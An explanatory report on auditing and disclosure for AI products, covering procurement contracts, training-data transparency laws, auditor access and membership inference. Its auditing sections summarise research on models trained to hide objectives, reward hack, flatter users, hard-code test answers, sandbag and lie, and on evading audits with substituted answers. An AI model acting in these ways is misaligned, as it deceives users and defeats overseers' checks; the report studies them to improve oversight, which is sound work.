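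A doctor on a night shift has little use for a description of training data, but a purchasing committee that reads it carefully once could keep a bad product away from every patient. How often clinicians open the labels is therefore the wrong measure of their usefulness. However, this does not show that many committees have read the labels or rejected a product because of them, and the requirement will have lasted less than two years.

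There is better evidence on whether hospitals test what they buy. Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 survey, conducted before the labels became compulsory. Among hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had checked their accuracy on local data and 44% had checked them for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger health systems were more likely to have made these checks. Many hospitals do check their models, but a disclosure rule that relies on them to follow up will protect patients unevenly.

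### What to put in the contract

A buyer can ask for by contract what the law does not require. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the 31 attributes in the purchase agreement, and again with every update to the model. The city could ask its vendor for four things:

- The city's auditor may run invented claims through the product and examine the old fraud cases in confidence. The vendor must obtain matching rights from the provider, or the audit will stop at the vendor's own software.
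- The vendor gives 60 days' notice of any change to the model and keeps the old version running in the meantime.
- Before the purchase and before each change, the vendor scores the same 1,000 closed claims without knowing how they turned out. The city may refuse an update that flags more honest claimants.
- The vendor records which version of the product produced each score, so that the city can compare versions with what its investigators found.

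For example, in 2026 Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, was trying out AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In the first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so the clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. This doesn't prove that the AI was wrong each time, but nobody could have asked whether it was without records of both decisions.

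Small buyers have little chance of getting all four terms. Cobbe and colleagues explain that providers generally offer smaller customers a take-it-or-leave-it standard contract that disclaims responsibility for what happens when people use the service. They can do this because a provider with thousands of customers can easily lose one vendor, while that vendor may have built its whole product on the provider's model. If the provider gives the vendor no notice, the vendor cannot promise the city 60 days' notice.

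Using contractual rights also costs money, so a right to audit is worth little to a town that cannot pay an auditor. Several towns could buy the product together and share the cost of testing it, although each would still need to check the results for its own claimants. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission has published model contract clauses for AI. A town can use these instead of paying to draft its own, but vendors do not have to accept them.

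Even a small town can check a product for unannounced changes without the vendor's help, unless its contract forbids this. It could submit the same 200 closed claims every month and compare the scores. Any shift beyond the product's usual random variation must come from a change in the product.

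## What have laws requiring training-data disclosure produced?

Even a town too small to bargain with its vendor can read what the law requires model providers to publish. California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish information about their training data since January 2026. The European Union's AI Act has required a public summary for new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this requirement in August 2026. The largest developers have published disclosures, mostly in general terms. OpenAI's European summaries contain noticeably more information than its Californian one.

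### What the two laws require

AB 2013 applies to anyone who offers the public in California a generative AI system released since the start of 2022, even for free. It also applies to companies that substantially modify another company's model, which can include fine-tuning it, as Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026), in *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*, explain. California's *Civil Code section 3111* lists twelve items for the developer to cover on its website, in what the statute calls a "high-level summary":

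- the sources or owners of the datasets, how the data serve the system's purpose, how many data points there are, and of what types
- whether the data include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, personal information or aggregate consumer information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data, when it collected them, when it first used them, and whether it used synthetic data

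Shen and colleagues trace in an appendix how legislators weakened the bill. A committee of the state assembly argued that Californians needed to know what data had gone into AI products to choose sensibly between them. The California Labor Federation supported the bill because employers might use AI to hire and assess workers. Industry groups objected that it was vague and threatened trade secrets. Legislators then replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary", accepted ranges in place of exact counts, and limited the law to generative AI. The last change probably excludes many of the tools that worried the Labor Federation, since a model that only ranks job applicants generates no content. The city's fraud score may be excluded for the same reason, and because the vendor sells it to cities and not to the public.

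The AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The summary should be "comprehensive in its scope rather than technically detailed", according to the Act's preamble, cited in a presentation by the AI Office (2025), the part of the European Commission that supervises model providers. Unlike California, the EU prescribes a form for disclosure. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets what the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, providers that scrape websites must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content scraped. Small companies may list 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. If a private dataset comes from a third party without a commercial licence from the rights holders, providers must name it only if it is publicly known.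 Otherwise, they need only describe it in general terms.

### What OpenAI published

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is about 300 words long and covers all the company's systems at once. It lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and puts the total at "trillions of tokens". The statute requires developers to say whether the datasets include any copyrighted material or are entirely in the public domain. OpenAI answers that it uses "data that may be protected by copyright and data in the public domain", which would be true of almost any large collection of text.

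OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), prepared for the EU, covers one model in seven pages. OpenAI trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. These are the highest ranges on the form, so a company with ten times as much data would tick the same boxes. The summary names one large public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl, and OpenAI's own crawler, GPTBot.

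Other answers are less informative. Asked for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI listed kinds of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals", but named no domains. The European Commission had promised rights holders detailed information about scraped data in its *General FAQ*. Asked whether it has commercial licensing agreements with rights holders, OpenAI ticked "other" rather than "yes" or "no" and described its partnerships in general terms.

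The table compares what three readers could learn from the two documents.

| Reader | From the California summary | From the EU summary | From neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A writer with essays on a personal website | The data may include copyrighted works | OpenAI used text from Common Crawl and pages collected by GPTBot | Whether the essays were in the training data |
| A privacy advocate | The data may include personal information, and users can opt out | OpenAI may train on people's use of ChatGPT and Codex, depending on their settings | How much personal information remained after filtering, and about whom |
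| A safety researcher | OpenAI used synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 produced some of it | Which other companies' models produced the rest, and whether test questions were in the data |

The writer can check whether Common Crawl, which is public, contains the essays, and the website's logs may show visits from OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot. But OpenAI filtered the data it collected, so finding the essays in Common Crawl would not prove that the model was trained on them.

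The privacy advocate learns which products supply training data, but nothing about any individual. Asking the companies directly has not worked either. NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA* reports that researchers formally requested personal data from companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and that none of the replies addressed the question about training data.

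Safety researchers may have gained the most. Hidden traits can pass between related models through synthetic data, so researchers can use a list of the models that generated the data to decide which ones to test. OpenAI's list is incomplete because the company also used its own specialised models and other companies' models without naming them.

Google's summary under California's law is about as brief as OpenAI's and covers all its generative services, from advertising to YouTube. Anthropic's is the most detailed of the three and tries to address every required item. The *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) from Inflection AI, a smaller developer, also follows the statute's list point by point. Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three large companies' documents is specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects many other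 developers to model their summaries on those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which would make vague summaries standard in the industry.

### The specification gap

The writer has run into what Shen and colleagues would call a specification gap, a mismatch between a law's purpose and the information it requires. To find out whether the essays were in the training data, the writer needs membership access, which means a yes-or-no answer about a given item. No current law requires developers to provide it. California and the EU mostly require descriptions of the data, which also would not let an auditor judge how representative the data are. The twelve items required by AB 2013 do not include who labelled the data or what they earned.

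This is partly because AB 2013 has too many purposes. Its supporters hoped it would protect privacy and copyright, reduce bias, help with false outputs and inform consumers. Shen and colleagues recommend that legislators choose a clear aim and then work out what it requires. A law for copyright owners could drop most of the twelve items and require developers to run a lookup service instead. That would be more useful to the writer, although the service could be costly and might reveal how a developer prepares its data.

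### The enforcement gap

Advocates of data disclosure often compare it to the nutrition label on food. Shen and colleagues find that the comparison supports a less hopeful conclusion. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples of food in 1994, the labels on 48% of the products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, later stopped using random sampling to check them. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA won only two court injunctions against misleading labels.

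Competitors can sometimes challenge misleading labels in court. In 2014 the juice maker POM Wonderful won the right to sue Coca-Cola over the label on a pomegranate drink. But such lawsuits are expensive, and Shen and colleagues think they have done little to make labels more reliable in general.

These figures are old and concern vitamins, but they are still worrying for AI because food labels are much easier to check. A laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice and compare the result with the label, but no comparable laboratory test shows whether a company has taken "steps to reduce" the personal information in its data. The FDA also employs many food scientists, while government agencies have few experts in AI.

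California's AB 2013 names no enforcement agency and sets no penalty of its own. It would likely be enforced through the state's Unfair Competition Law, under which the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce AB 2013. The European Commission can now fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can also inspect models and restrict market access, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

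For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% is €300 million. California's penalties would reach that level only after more than 100,000 violations, so the total depends largely on what a court would count as a violation. If it counted each missing item once, a developer that published nothing would owe at most $30,000. If it counted a separate violation for each Californian who used the system, the total could be very large.

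Full disclosure could cost a developer much more than $30,000. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement equals California's maximum penalty for 600,000 violations. A developer concerned only with money might publish little and risk the penalty. Private lawsuits add little pressure, because plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must show that the missing disclosure itself cost them money, and those who win can obtain only a court order or the return of money. Most would do better to sue under copyright or privacy law. A copyright owner, for example, could more easily show harm from the copying.

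The dates of OpenAI's European summaries suggest that fines matter. The first versions of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) are dated 29 and 30 July 2026, just before the Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August. The duty to publish had already applied to new models for almost a year.

### The impact gap

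Even if the summaries were detailed and regulators checked every one, developers might go on using the same data. Shen and colleagues call this the impact gap. For disclosure to change what a company does, people have to understand the information and have an alternative, and the company has to care about losing them.

Each of these conditions can fail. American home buyers face some 50 disclosure forms, which overwhelm them and do not stop predatory lending. Consumers who fully understood an AI developer's summary might still have no alternative, because most developers train on as much of the internet as they can get. OpenAI and Google both state in their California summaries that their training data may include personal information, so the summaries would not help someone who wanted a chatbot trained without it choose between the two companies.

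A company can also comply in a way that defeats the purpose. After the United States required food makers to label sesame as an allergen, more products listed sesame, because companies are less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. People with the allergy then had fewer foods to choose from. An AI developer can similarly write that its data "may include" copyrighted and personal material, a statement that is safe for the developer whatever the data contain. Orr calls this kind of compliance "transparency theater," a phrase borrowed from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek.

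Most of this evidence comes from other industries, and the AI laws are too new for anyone to know how much effect they will have. The sesame case gives some reason for caution, because it shows that a labelling rule can have a large effect on companies, but not the intended one.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued California in federal court before AB 2013 took effect. It argues that the law forces it to speak about how it builds Grok, in violation of the First Amendment, and takes its trade secrets without compensation, in violation of the Fifth. It also considers the law too vague. Even a partial account of its sources, it says, could tell competitors which data to collect for their own models. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which the state would need a compelling reason for the law and would have to show that the law was closely tailored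 to it.

California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, so the law faces an easier First Amendment test. It argues that the summaries help people compare systems and judge where biases might come from. It also says xAI has not identified any trade secret that it would have to publish.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. Popular AI explains that he treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the argument on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so its outcome will not settle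 the constitutional questions.

xAI's claim about trade secrets looks weak as applied to the summaries published so far. xAI has posted one itself, in terms about as broad as OpenAI's, and it is hard to see what a competitor could learn from it. The claim would be stronger against a demand for a full list of sources. This puts California in an awkward position. Its lawyers defend the law partly by stressing how little detail it requires, but the lack of detail is the main reason the summaries are of so little use. xAI makes a similar point when it argues that the law does not make clear how the information would help consumers. Shen and colleagues agree about the problem, though they would fix the law where xAI would strike it down.

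The court could also allow some requirements and block others. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that in November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the rules on indirect emissions and on financial risks from climate change. The ruling shows that a disclosure law can survive in part, though a ruling about emissions is not a reliable guide to one about training data.

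### Can developers write useful disclosures?

Even a willing developer may not know how to write something that outsiders can use. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a written policy would help. In two experiments, 194 graduate students, most of whom had worked in data science or software, wrote explanations for an imaginary device that screens diabetics for eye disease. Each student had about eight hours to write a general guide to the device that a nurse might use and an explanation of a single result that a patient might take home.

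The first experiment gave 124 students different versions of a policy. Some received only one sentence from a White House document on AI rights, which asked for plain language and clear explanations, while others also received a detailed list of requirements. Some versions said the purpose was to help people work with the AI, some said it was to preserve people's dignity, and others gave no purpose. These differences had little effect. Students mostly wrote down what they already found natural to report, such as the model's accuracy, and often claimed to have met requirements that they plainly had not.

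In the second experiment, 70 students received the detailed policy and knew that their grades depended on following it. They met more of the requirements, but their explanations hardly improved. The researchers judged that 88% of the explanations for patients in the first experiment and 86% in the second required knowledge of machine learning. One student gave the patient a row of raw numbers showing how much each pixel along the top edge of the eye scan had contributed to the result. Only four of the explanations for patients across both experiments passed a test for an eighth-grade reading level. Enforcement did help with the general guides, in which students paid more attention to how nurses would use the device and what could go wrong.

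A few students wrote good explanations in the same time. The best told the patient what the scan had found, what the disease could do to their sight, and that they should see a specialist urgently.

The comparison between the experiments doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement, because the two groups took the course in different semesters and only the second was told which readers to write for. The researchers also judged the explanations themselves instead of trying them on nurses and patients. A company, unlike the students, could hire a doctor or a professional writer, and explaining a diagnosis is a different task from describing a dataset. The experiments still give a good reason to doubt that a law can produce useful documents just by requiring clarity and punishing those who fail to provide it. Nahar and colleagues recommend giving developers more concrete instructions, such as to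 interview the people who will read the explanation, and training developers to follow them.

### The defence of these laws

These laws are very new, and OpenAI's two summaries suggest that a law's design affects how much a company discloses. OpenAI gave California 300 words about everything it sells and the EU seven pages about one model. The EU's form had more specific questions, and the Commission could fine a company that did not answer them. It is too early to conclude from California's experience that such laws cannot work.

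Outsiders can also try to disprove a published statement. In the California summary, OpenAI says it began collecting data in about 2018. In the summary for GPT-6 Astra, it dates its crawled data to roughly March 2013 through May 2026. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so someone else presumably collected the oldest pages. The dates may well be consistent if OpenAI began acquiring other people's archives in 2018. With both dates published, a regulator can more easily ask who collected those pages and on what terms.

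This defence works better for the European summaries, because a provider that ticks "no" when asked whether it used a certain kind of data has made a claim that an employee or a data supplier could contradict, whereas nobody can refute a statement that data "may" include personal information. Outsiders still have limited technical means of checking such claims, so Shen and colleagues expect regulators to rely partly on complaints from people who know the truth.

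Finally, governments can require more detailed disclosure. The Commission could insist that OpenAI name the domains it scraped, without any new legislation. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), as introduced, would let copyright owners demand a list of their works in a model's training data, and sue for at least $1,000 per violation if the developer did not respond. A writer could then find out whether their essays were used, which is much more than they can learn from the general descriptions that California is now defending in court. Wu (2025), in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus*, reports that a lawyer for OpenAI asked California's legislators not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the data.

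## How much access does an outside auditor need to find a fault?

A published summary of the training data might help the city council's auditor decide where to look for a fault in the fraud score, but the auditor has to examine the product itself to find one. The vendor would probably offer black-box access, which would let the auditor submit invented claims and read their scores. According to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), outside auditors generally get no more than this before a model's release. Brundage and colleagues likewise describe deeper access as highly limited.

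Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on which ones they choose. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor who has the weights can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, and can train the model a little further to see whether abilities the developer tried to remove come back.

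Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. With black-box access, an auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With access to the model's internal activity, the auditor could test whether that activity contains any trace of the user's politics. Finding no trace would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of conversations in which the chatbot didn't pander.

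Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. Even if Google is right about source code, auditors might still need to see inside the model, because source code doesn't contain the weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* takes a middle position, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access works for any kind of model, carries less risk for the company, and shows how the system would behave in practice.

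### Finding planted flaws with queries alone

Black-box access can be enough when a system has few inputs and the fault shows in its outputs. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight small models to predict death or dependency after a stroke from 25 facts about each patient. They then made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. Some underestimated the risk for a subgroup, and others treated an established risk factor as protective. The rest had a sudden jump or drop in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke.

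OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. It could run code that sent invented patients to the model and analysed the predictions, but it could not see the weights. Its instructions did not mention planted flaws. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, typically in about 15 minutes.

Astra also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of its reports, and 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of the failures described real irregularities that were too small to count, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. An auditor who passed on the whole list would lead the vendor to investigate many faults that hardly matter.

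Access to the weights made little difference to how accurately Astra described a model. For two unaltered neural networks, its description captured 95.1% of the variation in the outputs with the weights and 94.7% with only queries. However, Liu and Yang did not test whether the weights helped Astra find flaws.

The fraud score is harder to test because its inputs also include caseworkers' notes. If all 25 facts about a stroke patient were answers to yes-or-no questions, there would be about 34 million possible patients, and a computer could try every one. A 20-word note drawn from a vocabulary of only 1,000 words could take 10⁶⁰ forms. Most would be nonsense, but an auditor who ran as many queries as was practical could still miss a flaw that depended on an unusual phrase.

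### A model with a hidden objective

A fault is even harder to find if someone has trained the model to conceal it. To test auditors, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue an objective and keep it secret. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means pursuing high scores from the system that grades a model's answers in training, whether or not those answers serve the user. Four teams of researchers then tried to discover the objective.

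*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams succeeded. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages through an interface.

This result fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, but four teams are too few to show much. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without access. The teams may also have differed in skill. And the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell which mattered more.

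The game is difficult to repeat with people because nobody can play it again once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible, and describes an experiment in which AI agents played instead. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Running many agents at once and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

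Anthropic says two kinds of tool were the key to winning the game. One searches the training data by meaning, and the other translates a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. This is better evidence than the four teams provide, but it concerns the same single model, and the researchers used the game both to develop and to test the agents. The agents also failed in ways that people would not, such as losing track of a long investigation, so human auditors might benefit from different tools.

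Sheshadri and colleagues tested far more models, and their results favour black-box methods. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained every version not to confess. An AI investigator examined each version with various tools, then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

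With ordinary chat alone, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The three best tools raised the rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. All three were black-box tools that had another AI model write many varied prompts. Tools that read or alter internal activity helped only with some models. They raised the average rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that was easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on the hardest group.

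One reason is that the investigator often failed to use the evidence. For example, one model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A tool that read the model's internal activity found signs of the format used in programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

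Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and none of the tools that examined internal activity helped. But one black-box tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and found the favouritism in 29 of 32 attempts.

Researchers class that technique as black-box because it uses only text, but *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* notes that it requires more than standard access. If the city's contract provided for "black-box access" without further detail, the vendor could comply by giving the auditor an ordinary chat window.

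These results contradict Anthropic's less directly than they might seem to. The investigator in AuditBench had no training data to search, and data search was one of the two kinds of tool that mattered most in Anthropic's experiment. The investigator was also Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable one might make better use of evidence from inside the audited model. Still, more access does not guarantee success. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that a team of auditors with wide access could not reliably identify models that hid their abilities.

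### Varying access, queries and computing power

An auditor with little access might make up for it by testing more. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far this is possible by varying model access, data, and computing power together. By "data" they mean the queries an auditor sends and the answers that come back, not the model's training data, which their simulated auditors never received.

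Goyal and colleagues simulated each auditor with a probe, a small neural network. They trained the probes on examples with known answers, then tested them on new ones. They measured computing power by the number of weights in the probe and ran each combination of resources 64 times.

The researchers widened the probe's access from the model's output inwards. At first, the probe received only the model's final answer. It then also received the numbers behind that answer, such as the raw score that a model converts into a yes or no. Next, they added access to the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output.

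### Estimating a fairness gap

In the first experiment, the probe had to estimate a model's fairness gap, the difference between its rates of yes answers for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with gaps of various sizes, and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries and a model's answers to them.

Access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues explain that a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 among the larger probes. Larger probes also reduced it, by 0.02 to 0.10, but this may reflect the method more than fairness audits, because a human auditor could subtract one group's rate from the other's with almost no computing power.

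A loan model shows why the number of queries matters so much. Suppose an auditor tests it on *n* tenants and *n* homeowners. The gap the auditor observes will vary from one sample to the next, and the standard error measures by how much:

standard error = √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* )

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the approval rates for the two groups. If both are 50% and the auditor tests 200 people per group, the standard error of the gap is √(0.25/200 + 0.25/200) = 0.05. An estimate usually falls within two standard errors of the true value, so a model that treats the groups alike could show a gap of eight percentage points. With 2,000 people per group, the standard error is 0.016, and a gap of eight points would almost certainly be real.

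The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so testing ten times as many people cuts it only to about a third. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) derives a similar rule for black-box audits of real populations, in which the required sample grows with the inverse square of the allowed error. An auditor with every weight in the model would still have to find out how it treats a few thousand realistic applicants.

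Auditing the fraud score would require larger samples than detecting the eight-point gap, because the score flags few people. Suppose it flags 5% of honest tenants and 3% of honest homeowners. With 200 claims per group, the standard error of that two-point gap is also two points, so the auditor could not tell the gap from chance. With 2,000 per group, the standard error falls to 0.6 points, and the gap becomes clear.

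### Detecting answers that are not the model's own

All this assumes the answers are genuine. In the second experiment, a dishonest developer ran the model on a different input and reported the result as the answer to the auditor's query. In the city, the auditor might submit a tenant's claim and unknowingly receive the score for a homeowner's. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small models and used the probe to predict whether each answer was genuine.

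They measured success by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC reported for Epic's sepsis score. Here it is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of false answers the probe catches against the share of genuine answers it wrongly flags, at every possible threshold.

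For example, suppose a probe gives suspicion ratings of 0.9 and 0.4 to two false answers, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two genuine ones. There are four ways to pair a false answer with a genuine one. The false answer has the higher rating in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

When the probe received only yes-or-no answers, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, the level of chance, regardless of its size or the number of queries. A false "yes" looks the same as a correct one to anyone who doesn't already know how the model should respond. Adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it keeps information about the input that later layers lose. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model.

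Access was decisive in this experiment, but detection remained difficult. Access raised the average AUROC only to about 0.69, although that average includes probes trained on just one query per model. Detection also depended on how carefully the developer chose the substitute input. In the main experiment, the developer chose one on which the model was roughly as confident as on the real input. When Goyal and colleagues dropped that precaution, the raw score alone allowed near-perfect detection.

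The experiment also assumed that the developer would hand over the real internal activity behind each false answer. A more determined developer could forge that activity too, though forging several consistent layers is harder than changing a no to a yes.

### Detecting lies

The third experiment used four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of replies labelled as honest or as lies. In them, a user asked whether a statement was true, such as the statement that Bishkek is a city. In some transcripts, separate instructions told the model to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had those instructions and gave a wrong answer that it would otherwise have got right. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

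The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probes. Each row adds to the access in the row above.

| What the probe received | After training on 100 transcripts | After training on 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| A summary of the probabilities the model gave to its words | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
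| Five deeper hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Access to one hidden layer gave nearly all the benefit of seeing inside the model. With that layer, 100 transcripts gave slightly better results than 3,000 transcripts without it. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger never raised the average AUROC by more than 0.035.

The averages hide large differences between models. In a comparison using smaller probes, the text alone gave an AUROC of 0.91 for Gemma, and full access added 0.08. For Mistral, the text alone gave only 0.78, and full access added 0.21. A regulator who set access requirements after testing only Gemma would probably require too little access for Mistral.

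The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training examples. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The new lies included denying knowledge to a user who had announced a harmful purpose, deliberately choosing a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and misdescribing the model's own character. On the multiple-choice lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. Probes with access to hidden layers did slightly worse on new kinds of lie, on average, when they were trained on more of the original lies.

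Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, rather than lying in general. Such an instruction can leave traces in the hidden layers. The results for Llama fit this explanation. Its probes lost the least on lies about character, and some of those transcripts also contained instructions to lie.

For a real audit, 0.67 is the more relevant figure because an auditor seldom knows in advance what kind of lie to look for. Even a very good detector can raise many false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 replies are lies, and a probe catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the honest replies. The auditor would have to sort through about 500 honest replies to find the nine lies.

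### Matching access to the question

The access an auditor needs depends on the question. If the council wants to know whether the score flags honest tenants more often than honest homeowners, the auditor needs thousands of realistic claims and almost nothing from inside the model. If the council suspects that the vendor is returning false scores during the audit, the auditor also needs to see the model's internal activity. To look for a concealed objective, the auditor should ask for the weights and the training data, though even both might not reveal it.

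Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could bargain over these resources, so that a company unwilling to reveal a model's internals might offer more queries instead. That would help a fairness audit but not an audit for substituted answers, because the probe did no better than chance however many yes-or-no answers it received. Auditors can't use these figures to set terms for a real product, because the models in the first two experiments were tiny, with only five inputs each, and a different kind of probe might have needed less access.

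Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors state what access they had and which methods they used. Otherwise, the council could not tell whether an auditor who reported "no fault found" had tested 200 invented claims or spent a month examining the weights.

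## Can an outsider check that a disclosure is true?

The fraud-score vendor could give the city's auditor 3,000 old cases and say it used them to adapt the model. The auditor would have only the vendor's word that these were the cases it used, because a finished model is a long list of numbers with no record of the data that produced it. Regulators do little to enforce disclosure laws, so outsiders have good reason to want their own way to check.

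The vendor could falsify its list by padding it with cases it never used, perhaps to make the data look more representative, or by omitting cases it did use, perhaps because it had no right to them. Shen and colleagues use the statistical terms "precision" for whether everything on the list was used and "recall" for whether everything used was on the list.

Padding is easier to catch than omissions. Suppose the vendor never used 5% of the listed cases, and the auditor has a perfect test of whether the model learned from a given case. If the auditor tests 60 listed cases at random, the chance of finding at least one unused case is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The same test hardly helps with omissions, because the auditor doesn't know which unlisted cases to test. The missing cases could have come from any city, and text missing from the model provider's list could have come from anywhere on the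 internet.

### Membership inference

No perfect test exists. The closest is membership inference, an attempt to infer from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues showed in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) that it could succeed against models trained with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. With language models, the usual clue is that a model predicts text from its training data slightly better than comparable new text. But a model can predict a standard benefits letter well without having seen it, because it has seen others like it.

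Early tests on language models made the method look better than it was. One benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as the training data and articles from after 2023 as the new text. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple program that counted words and never consulted the model identified 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones. The program did this by learning to tell old articles from new ones.

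Wang and colleagues built a fairer test from models whose developers publish the order of the training data. They took a copy of each model saved partway through training and compared text already used to train it with text scheduled for later in the same shuffled sequence. On models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, none of six published methods had an AUC significantly above 0.5, the level expected by chance.

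Methods that need more computation do better. They compare the model with reference models trained without the item, to allow for how predictable the item is anyway. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) applied one of the strongest of these methods to models with up to a billion weights. The method worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, and it required training many reference models.

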